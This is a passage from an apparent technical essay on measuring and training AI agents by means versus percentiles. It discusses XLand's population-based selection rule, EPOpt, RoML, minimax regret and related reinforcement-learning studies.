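The plain mean rises equally with both improvements. The trimmed mean rises with neither, because it drops the outlier and had already dropped the failures before they were repaired. The capped mean and the 10th percentile rise only with the repairs. If the agent had started with 20 zeros and the developers had repaired ten, the capped mean would still have risen by 0.1, while the 10th percentile would have stayed at 0, so the capped mean is the better measure of progress here.

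Many tests have a maximum and minimum score, which limits how much one task can change the mean. *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research* scores 62 tasks from 0 to 100, so no single task can change an agent's mean by more than about 1.6 points. The agent DSH leads OpenClaw by 2.4 points in average outcome quality, which would take at least two tasks to produce. Codex leads OpenClaw by 6.1 points, which would take at least four.

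Capping discards the difference between an agent that just reaches the cap and one that far exceeds it. It also doesn't change the choice between A and B. Neither agent scores above 1, so the capped mean still favours A, whose extra 0.15 on 85 levels outweighs B's extra 0.5 on 15. Someone who objects to that trade-off is objecting to averaging itself, and needs an argument other than the one about outliers.

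### Expected utility and quantile maximisation

Economists have studied the same disagreement as a question about lotteries. Here the lottery is a randomly drawn level and the prize is the agent's score on it. Under expected utility theory, a person assigns a number, the utility, to each prize and chooses the lottery with the highest average utility. Under quantile maximisation, which Manski proposed, the person picks a percentile and chooses the lottery with the best prize at that percentile. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, worked out which axioms a person's choices must satisfy to fit quantile maximisation.

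The main argument for expected utility rests on the independence axiom. If someone prefers lottery X to lottery Y, then mixing both with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, should not reverse the preference. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone who accepts this axiom and a few milder ones will choose as if maximising the average of some utility function.

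Percentiles violate the axiom. Adding 60 levels on which both agents score 1 reverses their order at the 10th percentile, putting A ahead of B, just as adding 60 near-copies of easy levels did earlier. The means rise to 0.853 for A and 0.820 for B, so A still has the higher mean, and adding more levels on which the agents score equally would never change that order.

A defender of the 10th percentile can reply that the added levels reduce A's share of complete failures from 15% to 9.4%, which may matter to a company that has promised good results on nine jobs out of ten. But such a company has a pass mark, and the share of levels above a pass mark is an average in which each level counts as 1 or 0, so ranking agents by that share satisfies the independence axiom. With a pass mark of 0.4, B is ahead both before and after the 60 levels are added.

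Expected utility doesn't require averaging the raw scores, either. A user who cares most about the first signs of success could take the square root of each score before averaging, which raises low scores more than high ones. A then averages 0.806 and B averages 0.842, so B wins without any use of percentiles.

That example also shows the main weakness of averages. The square root is an increasing function, so it keeps every score in the same order, and yet it reversed the ranking of the agents. Unless the evaluator can justify one scale over the other, the mean gives no stable answer. Percentiles avoid the problem. Manski proved that for any strictly increasing function m,

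k-th percentile of m(score) = m(k-th percentile of the score).

An agent that is ahead at the 10th percentile stays ahead if the scores are converted to any other scale that keeps them in the same order. Rostek cites a result by the economist Christopher Chambers that makes this a strong argument. It shows that quantiles are essentially the only rules that use just the order of outcomes and never prefer a dominated option. Quantiles even work for grades from A to F, which have an order but no distances between them.

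This protection against rescaling holds only if the same rescaling applies to every level. Replacing the reference return on only some levels changes which levels are at the bottom, and can change any percentile. An evaluator who uses percentiles doesn't have to decide how much better 0.8 is than 0.4, but still has to decide whether 0.4 on one level is better or worse than 0.5 on another. The protection also fails if the evaluator calculates a percentile by interpolating between two scores.

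Rostek shows that the percentile a person chooses measures their aversion to bad outcomes. Agent B scores higher than agent A up to the 15th percentile, and A scores higher from the 16th, so an evaluator who chooses the percentile k is also deciding how much risk to accept. A user may want to accept a different amount.

This aversion is unusual, as Rostek's model of prescription-drug insurance illustrates. At a fair price, all risk-averse people who maximise expected utility buy full cover. Among people who maximise a percentile, only those who maximise the very worst outcome buy full cover, and some buy no insurance. Likewise, a person who judges agents by the 10th percentile has no reason to fix failures that affect only 5% of levels. Rostek concludes that quantile maximisation is unsuitable where the spread of outcomes matters, and Manski does not regard it as superior to maximising expected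 utility.

### When a zero is costly and when it is harmless

Much of the disagreement arises because scores can omit the harm a failure does. A zero may mean that the agent did nothing, or that it deleted the customer's files. If the evaluator can quantify this harm, the mean can include it. Suppose each complete failure subtracts c points in addition to the missing score. A's average is then 0.765 − 0.15c, and B's remains 0.7125 because B never scores zero. The two are equal at c = 0.35. If c is higher than that, about a third of the value of a perfect result, B is the better choice even on the mean.

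A score of zero can also matter less than it seems to. If users notice A's failures immediately and can pass those levels to B without any loss, the average score is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.84, which is higher than either agent's average alone. An obvious failure may then be preferable to a mediocre result that nobody thinks to check.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate harmless failures, such as formatting errors, from harmful ones. Their safety score is

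1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations),

where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. They keep this score out of their overall reliability average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still look good there. The safety score has the same weakness on a smaller scale. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits minor violations on 4%. The two look different only because Rabanser and colleagues also report severity separately. They recommend treating any decline in the safety measures as a breach of a hard limit, not as something that better results elsewhere can offset.

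Low percentiles are no substitute for limits on the rate of dangerous failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and an industrial standard whose strictest level requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. A 10th percentile cannot detect failures that rare. It is most useful when failures are harmful but tolerable and nobody has been able to estimate the harm.

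### When to use the median or the 90th percentile

Some users have good reason to ignore the bottom of the distribution. If an agent writes programs and automatic tests can reliably tell whether they work, a user can run it many times and keep the best result. If each attempt on a level is independent, the best of m attempts is as likely as not to exceed the percentile p of a single attempt for which

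(p/100)^m = 1/2.

For three attempts, p is about 79, and for seven it is about 91. So the 90th percentile of an agent's attempts is roughly what someone gets by making seven attempts and keeping the best.

An agent's best attempt can score far above its average. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent based on GPT-5 attempted real AI research problems three times each. On one problem its average score was 30.75 and its best was 80.4, so the other two attempts averaged about 6. On programming tasks, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found a gap of up to 24.9 percentage points between the share of tasks an agent solved in at least one of several attempts and the share it solved in all of them. *Don't Lose the Thread* calls success in any attempt an upper bound on what a model can do, which is useful when something can verify the answers.

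These are percentiles over attempts on the same level. A 90th percentile over levels is useful to someone who can choose which levels to give the agent. Agent C, which scores 1 on 40 levels and 0 on 60, is a poor general assistant. But a laboratory that has 100 open problems, would be glad to solve any of them, and can check the solutions should prefer C to agent D, which scores 0.3 on all 100.

The median suits a user who wants to know what to expect on a typical level. It is also safer when many levels may be faulty, because it can still show progress when almost half of them are impossible. The AdA team used the median to compare the agent with people on 30 hand-written levels. The 20th percentile of those scores would have been the sixth lowest, and the team had chosen the levels for variety instead of sampling them from a population.

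When several judges grade the same result, using the median also protects against dishonest or biased grades. Rostek gives the example of a government that asks citizens how dense a road network they want, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it builds the average, almost everyone has a reason to exaggerate, even with answers capped at 0 and 1. Nobody can gain by answering dishonestly if it builds the median instead. Similarly, one biased judge can shift the mean grade much more easily than the median.

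### When each argument holds

The four arguments depend on different facts about the test and its users, so an evaluator can accept one and reject another.

| Argument for a low percentile | Holds when | Better measure otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Averages hide rare failures | The failing share of levels reaches the percentile's cut-off | Lower-tail mean |
| Nobody knows how people will use the agent | Use may shift towards levels that the agent fails and the test contains; even then, the lower-tail mean gives the stronger guarantee | Mean, weighted by known use |
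| A low percentile guarantees a minimum on most levels | Scores mean the same on every level, and users have no single pass mark | Share of levels above the pass mark |
| Gains on a few levels can dominate a mean | Scores have no upper limit, and no cap is easy to justify | Capped mean |

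## What happens when training tries to raise several percentiles at once

Anyone convinced by one of these arguments may want to raise an agent's low percentiles through training as well as report them. But an agent's network uses the same parameters on every level, so a change that helps on the worst levels can hurt on the others. In published experiments, the effect on the other levels ranges from no measurable loss to a loss far larger than the gain on the worst levels.

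### Why percentiles can conflict

Training usually improves a network by following a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the average score fastest. Let g_H be the gradient for the hard levels and g_E the gradient for the easy ones. A small step of size η along g_H changes the average score on the easy levels by about

η · (g_E · g_H),

where the product in brackets is the dot product of the two vectors. If it is positive, practice on hard levels also helps on easy ones. This is likely early in training, because an agent that cannot yet steer or pick things up needs the same skills everywhere. If it is negative, the easy levels get worse. A step that mixes the two gradients can still improve both groups, unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

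*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which raising a low percentile lowers a high one. Two T-shaped mazes look identical to the agent, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Reaching the goal earns 1 and choosing the wrong side earns −1. An agent that always turns left scores 1 on one maze and −1 on the other, while an agent that tosses a coin averages 0 on both. If half of the test levels are of each kind, switching from always turning left to tossing a coin raises the 10th percentile of the levels' average scores from −1 to 0 and lowers the 90th from 1 to 0. Training cannot avoid this trade-off, because the agent cannot tell the mazes apart.

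Most conflicts between percentiles are less absolute. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) describes an environment with a short route to the target across an exposed bridge and a longer route that avoids it. Rain makes the bridge slippery, and the agent doesn't know in advance how heavy the rain will be on each level. A standard training method taught the agent to take the bridge despite rare falls. Methods that trained for the worst 1% of levels taught it to take the longer route, which is slower on every dry level. An agent that could check the weather first could choose the better route for each level.

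Limited capacity and training time cause conflicts too. A small network may not have room for every skill, and training longer on hard levels leaves less time for easy ones. More capacity can ease these conflicts. For example, larger versions of AdA had both a higher median and a higher 20th percentile.

### How XLand's training used percentiles

Reinforcement learning in XLand trained each agent's network to raise the average return on that agent's current training levels, not to maximise percentiles. Stooke and colleagues used percentiles to decide which agents to copy, and therefore which training levels and settings to keep.

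Because most XLand levels are too easy or too hard for a given agent to learn from, a filter chooses the training levels. Stooke and colleagues ran the agent and a policy that acts at random for ten episodes each on every candidate level, and kept the level only if it passed three tests:

- The agent rarely gets a high return.
- The agent usually beats the random policy by some margin.
- The random policy does badly on average.

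As example thresholds, they describe rejecting a level if the agent scores more than 450 out of a possible 900 in any episode, if it fails to beat the random policy by at least 2 in any episode, or if the random policy averages 5 or more.

The second test excludes every level on which the agent earned nothing in all ten episodes. The levels at the very bottom of the percentile curve therefore enter training only after the agent learns something on other levels that earns it a reward there. The first test uses raw returns, so with a threshold of 450, a level whose best possible return is 300 can stay in training long after the agent has mastered it.

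The right thresholds change as the agent improves, so Stooke and colleagues trained several agents at once, each with its own thresholds and learning rate. This is population-based training, in which copies of successful agents replace unsuccessful ones. After the first 500 million steps, the system looked for a possible replacement every 100 million steps. From the third generation on, one agent could replace another only if

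- its 10th, 20th and 50th percentile scores were all at least as high, and
- the sum of its three scores was more than 1% higher.

If several pairs qualified, the system chose the one with the largest ratio between the sums. The replaced agent received the other's network, training levels and settings, and each setting then had a 50% chance of a small random change. An agent replaced within the last 250 million steps was exempt. The comparisons used a separate validation set of 2,900 combinations of world and game, which kept the test set out of the selection.

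### What the replacement rule prevents, and what it allows

Agents A, B and H from earlier sections illustrate the rule. A scores 0 on 15 levels and 0.9 on 85, B scores 0.5 on 15 and 0.75 on 85, and H scores 0 on 8 and 0.9 on 92.

| | 10th percentile | 20th percentile | Median | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.765 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.0 | 0.7125 |
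| Agent H | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.828 |

Selecting by the mean would replace B with A, introducing 15 complete failures. Selecting by the sum alone would replace A with B and lose 0.15 on most levels. Under XLand's rule, neither agent replaces the other, because each is worse at one or more of the three percentiles. Both stay in the population, which preserves two different ways of training that might each lead to a better agent.

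The rule does replace B with H, which is ahead at all three percentiles. H fails completely on eight levels and B on none, but these failures fall below the 10th percentile, and the rule prevents losses only at the three percentiles it compares.

Replacement can also stall under this rule. If each agent is ahead of every other at some percentile and behind it at another, no agent is replaced, however large the gains. An agent whose 10th percentile doubles can't replace another if its median is 0.001 lower, and a difference that small could easily be noise. Each network keeps learning during a stall, but good settings stop spreading through the population.

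Comparing more percentiles makes stalls more likely. If two agents are equally good and measurement errors are independent across percentiles, one agent will lead at all three percentiles in a quarter of comparisons, but almost never at all 51 percentiles of XLand's full measure. Real errors at neighbouring percentiles tend to go in the same direction, so the difference is smaller in practice, but it is still a good reason to compare three points instead of 51. The drawback is that noise alone will sometimes put one of two equal agents ahead at all three, and the 1% margin gives only modest protection against that.

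Stooke and colleagues used a different rule between generations. The best agent of each generation became a teacher, and the next generation imitated it for its first 4 billion steps, but only when the student was not already earning reward. From the third generation on, the teacher was the agent with the highest 10th percentile, even if another had a better median. Selection between generations can therefore still trade a lower median for a higher 10th percentile, which the replacement rule prevents within a generation.

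### Five generations of agents

The first two generations had to learn to earn any reward at all. XLand's ordinary reward discourages exploration because the agent cannot observe whether it is being rewarded, and moving an object might end a reward it is already getting. Stooke and colleagues therefore rewarded these agents for each change in whether the goal was satisfied. For example, an agent whose goal was to hold a purple sphere earned a reward each time it picked the sphere up or let it go. During this phase, the researchers selected agents by participation instead of percentiles.

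This taught agents to reach their goals but not to stay there, which is what the ordinary reward measures. The third generation was trained on the ordinary reward again and quickly outperformed its teacher.

Between the second and fifth generations, participation rose from 91% to 95%, the 10th percentile from 23% to 82%, and the median from 79% to 112%. The large gain at the 10th percentile did not lower the median. This is fairly weak evidence that percentiles can be raised together without a trade-off, because the earlier agent had learned from a reward that encouraged it to undo its own successes, which left it a lot of room to improve everywhere. A better test would start with an agent that already does well on its usual levels.

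Participation could hardly have risen further. Stooke and colleagues sort the levels on which the final agent earned nothing into four types and judge all of them impossible for both people and agents. One type requires the agent to make another player hold a particular object, and another requires it to put an opponent on a particular floor. The handful of unsolvable cases mentioned earlier are therefore types of level. Two of these types cover many levels each, and together the four can account for the whole 5%.

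Two sets of experiments, called ablations, removed parts of the training method to see how much each contributed. The first set covered early training, where the full method reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps. Removing the level filter and then the parts of the exploration reward lowered participation each time, and with all of these removed, the agent learned nothing useful.

The second set measured the 10th percentile after 20 billion steps of training with the ordinary reward. Training eight agents with fixed settings instead of using population-based training lowered the best agent's score by about 20%. Also using a simpler design in place of the network's goal-handling module lowered it by about another 30%. Removing the level filter reduced the score by about 65%. If each reduction applied to what remained after the previous one, the 10th percentile fell to about a fifth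 of its original value (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.35). The description of the last experiment could also mean that only the filter was removed, which would leave about 35%.

Either way, the choice of training levels mattered most. None of these ablations compares the percentile rule with selection by the mean, so they do not show how much the rule contributed. The 20% loss also includes the lost benefit of adjusting the learning rate during training, which any selection rule could have provided. For AdA, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* keeps the level filter and the teacher but trains the teacher without population-based training or a special exploration reward.

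### Training only on the worst tenth

A more direct method is to train on the levels where the agent does worst. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) did this for simulated robots. The researchers wanted a policy that would work on a real robot whose exact mass and friction were unknown, so they trained it on many simulated robots with different properties.

In each round, EPOpt samples 240 versions of the robot, runs one episode on each, and updates the policy using only the worst fraction ε of episodes. This trains for the average when ε = 100% and approximately maximises the lower-tail mean at 10% when ε = 10%. Starting with a small ε made learning unstable, because the updates mostly penalised bad episodes before the policy had found any good ones. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used all episodes for the first 100 rounds and the chosen fraction for the next 100.

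The table gives their results for a one-legged hopping robot, tested on a grid of masses, frictions and other properties. The last row is for a policy trained on a single robot with average properties.

| Episodes used | 5th percentile | 10th | 25th | Median | 90th | Reported mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,198 | 1,354 | 1,928 | 3,461 | 3,604 | 3,224 |
| Worst 50% | 984 | 1,196 | 1,969 | 3,430 | 3,567 | 3,122 |
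| Worst 20% | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,259 | 3,362 | 3,483 | 3,097 |
| Worst 10% | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,223 | 3,286 | 3,396 | 3,063 |
| Worst 5% | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,841 | 2,939 | 3,083 | 2,889 |
| All, single robot | 352 | 414 | 646 | 1,323 | 3,272 | 1,710 |

Training on many robots instead of one raised every percentile. Training on only the worst 10% of episodes then more than doubled the 10th percentile but lowered the median by 5% and the 90th percentile by 6%, which is a very good trade for most purposes. A return above 2,500 roughly means that the robot hopped forward without falling. The policy trained on all episodes fell short of that in more than a quarter of the test conditions, while the policy trained on the worst 10% did so in fewer than a tenth.

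XLand's replacement rule would have rejected this change because the median fell, even though the 5% loss at the median came with a 110% gain at the 10th percentile.

The effect on the mean is less clear than it looks in the table, because the mean of 3,224 in the first row does not fit the percentiles beside it. Even if every score below the 90th percentile were as high as those percentiles allow, the top tenth would have to average more than 5,100 to produce that mean, and the 90th percentile is only 3,604. If the percentiles are right, the policy trained on the worst tenth probably has the higher mean.

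Narrowing training further, to the worst 5% of episodes, raised the 5th percentile by 44 points but lowered every higher percentile in the table by between 200 and 400. This may be partly because each update then used only 12 episodes. Training on the worst half didn't work as a compromise either, since both the 5th and 10th percentiles were lower than with all episodes.

The jump at the 10th percentile also exaggerates the improvement. Between the worst 20% and the worst 10% settings, the 10th percentile rises by 1,015 points and the 5th by only 91. The share of conditions in which the robot does badly probably shrank from just above 10% to just below it, which was enough to make the 10th percentile score jump.

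### Sampling hard levels more often

EPOpt throws away most of its data. If it uses only a share α of the episodes, each update has about 1/α times the variance it would have with all of them, or about 20 times at α = 5%.

Training methods usually reduce noise by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the expected return, from each episode's return. This is harmless when the aim is to raise the average return. But when only the worst episodes count, changing the policy also changes which episodes those are, so the wrong baseline can push the policy in the wrong direction. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that performance dropped very quickly without a suitable baseline.

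Greenberg and colleagues proved that, if returns vary continuously, this second problem disappears when the method selects the worst levels instead of the worst episodes. A policy can change how well it does on a level but not how often the level comes up, so any of the usual baselines will work. Selecting by level also avoids training on episodes that went badly by chance, provided each level's score is averaged over enough runs.

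They tested two methods, both for agents that adapt to a new level over several episodes. The simpler one trains only on the worst levels in each batch. It failed to learn at all with a simulated running cheetah. The other, RoML, trains on all the data, but after each batch it adjusts the level generator to produce more levels like the worst fifth. In these experiments, a fifth of every batch still came from the original distribution.

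Greenberg and colleagues added RoML to two existing training methods, VariBAD and PEARL, in 18 experiments with simulated bodies whose mass, shape or target speed varied. They tested each version on 1,000 levels with 30 random seeds. RoML raised the lower-tail mean at 5% in all 18, although a few of the gains were within the noise. The overall mean rose slightly in five and fell in the other 13.

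| Experiment | Lower-tail mean at 5%, before → after | Mean, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, varying mass (VariBAD) | 1,072 → 1,259 | 1,558 → 1,581 |
| Cheetah, ten varying properties (VariBAD) | 1,126 → 1,227 | 1,893 → 1,819 |
| Humanoid, varying mass (VariBAD) | 1,283 → 1,378 | 1,645 → 1,580 |
| Cheetah, varying body (PEARL) | 800 → 808 | 1,655 → 1,437 |

In the first row, both measures improved. The next two rows show moderate trade-offs, where the tail gained 7% to 9% and the mean lost about 4%. In the last row, the mean fell 13% for a 1% gain in the tail, which hardly anyone would accept. The same method produced all four results, so a developer can't assume that a trade-off measured in one environment will hold in another.

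RoML has to keep updating its estimate of which levels are hard. Greenberg and colleagues also tried picking the worst 5 of the first 100 levels and training on those from then on. In one environment, the lower-tail mean was about the same as with ordinary training, and in three others it was lower.

Neither EPOpt nor RoML distinguishes hard levels from impossible ones. About 5% of XLand's test levels seem to be impossible. If the same share of training levels were impossible, training on the worst 5% would mean training on levels the agent can't learn anything from.

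### Minimax regret and why it can stagnate

Regret, which PAIRED estimates by comparing two agents, avoids that problem because it is 0 on an impossible level. Minimax regret means choosing the policy π that minimises the largest regret on any level:

minimise over π: max over levels of [ best possible return − return of π ].

In practice, one program generates levels to increase the agent's regret while the agent learns to reduce it. If the process reaches equilibrium, the agent's return is never more than some amount r below the best possible.

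This guarantee does not directly ensure a good score at low percentiles. On a level whose best return is V, an agent with regret of at most r has a normalised score of at least 1 − r/V. If r = 0.5, the score is at least 0.5 where the best return is 1, but the bound guarantees nothing where the best return is 0.5 or less. Levels with small best returns can therefore still have the lowest scores.

Beukman and colleagues identify a more serious problem, which they call regret stagnation. Suppose 100 levels consist of the two T-shaped mazes from earlier and 98 ordinary mazes. The agent can tell the two kinds apart, and reaching the goal in an ordinary maze gives a reward of 0.9. The best policy in the T-shaped mazes is to toss a coin, which leaves a regret of 1 on both. Regret on an ordinary maze is never more than 0.9, so the level generator keeps choosing the two T-shaped mazes, where the agent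 has nothing left to learn.

| Policy | Largest regret | 10th percentile of returns | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin, solves no ordinary maze | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin, solves every ordinary maze | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

These two policies score equally well under minimax regret, so an objective meant to protect the worst levels can leave the agent useless on 98 levels out of 100 without improving its performance on the other two.

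Beukman and colleagues address this by applying the objective repeatedly. Once the worst-case regret is as low as possible, their method fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels chosen so far. It then minimises the largest regret on the remaining levels, fixes that behaviour too, and continues until it has covered all levels. Each round keeps the earlier guarantees and cannot raise the worst regret on the levels not yet covered. In the example, the second round would teach the agent to solve the ordinary mazes.

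"Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design" reports that its algorithm, ReMiDi, significantly outperforms standard regret-based training where some regret is unavoidable. The paper describes ReMiDi as a proof of concept, because covering every level is infeasible in a large space. Behaviour fixed on earlier levels can also constrain later training. If a new level looks like an old one for the first few steps, the agent has to start it in the old way, even if another start would be better.

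### Training on levels the agent sometimes solves

Even without stagnation, developers cannot calculate regret on most levels, because they don't know the best possible return. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes two common estimates. One is the highest return the agent has achieved on the level minus the return its network predicts. The other averages the amounts by which results exceeded the prediction.

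Rutherford and colleagues tested both estimates on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, chosen to cover success rates from 0 to 1 evenly. The first estimate correlated slightly with the agent's success rate and not at all with how much the agent could still learn from a level. The second was only a little better. Training methods that use these estimates therefore spend much of their time on levels the agent has already mastered. Training worked well when Rutherford and colleagues used true regret, in environments simple enough to calculate it.

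Their alternative is to measure how much an agent could learn from a level by

p · (1 − p),

where p is the agent's success rate on it. This is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, about 0.05 at 95%, and 0 on levels that the agent always or never solves. At regular intervals, the method tests the agent on several thousand random levels (5,000 by default) and keeps those with the highest values, usually 1,000. By default, half of the training levels come from this selection and the other half are new random levels.

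On the worst levels out of 10,000 solvable ones, this method significantly outperformed the other methods, including plain random sampling, while the averages over all levels were similar. The method gives a value of 0 to any level the agent never solves, so it doesn't train on the worst levels as such. Like XLand's filter, it trains on levels just within the agent's reach and relies on the skills learned there carrying over to other levels.

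This method would also overvalue the T-shaped mazes. An agent that guesses at random succeeds half the time, which gives these mazes the highest possible value even though the agent can't improve on them. But half of the training levels are random, so the ordinary mazes would always remain in training.

### Costs that appear elsewhere

More recent experiments find similar trade-offs in finance and robotics, though none involves language-model agents. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) trained agents to manage an investment portfolio using past market data, with an objective that combines the mean and the lower-tail mean at 20%. Reducing the weight on the mean from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the lower-tail mean significantly and lowered the average return. However, a weight of 0.2 also produced a better lower-tail mean than training on the lower tail alone, probably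 because training was more stable. EPOpt's 100 initial rounds on all episodes and RoML's fixed share of ordinary levels serve a similar purpose, so some training on the whole distribution seems to help even a developer who cares only about the worst results.

*RCSP* (2026) uses an objective of the same kind to choose a robot's next movement. It simulates several possible futures for each movement, averages their rewards, and subtracts a multiple of the average risk in the most dangerous ones. The multiple makes the trade-off between reward and safety explicit, which XLand's replacement rule does not. The paper rejects using only the worst future because one freak simulation could then decide the movement.

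Improving an agent's worst results can also make it worse in ways the score barely reflects. In *DiffCVaR* (2026), a robot has to cross an area full of obstacles, and a method based on the lower-tail mean adjusts how cautiously it moves. With more obstacles than in training, the robot reached its goal in 88.2% of runs, compared with 42.4% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and collisions fell from 57.6% to 7.8%. The average return rose from 1.40 to 2.53, but the average journey took 16.25 time units instead of 5.85. Someone who compared only the returns would miss this slowdown, which might force a warehouse that needs quick deliveries to buy more robots.
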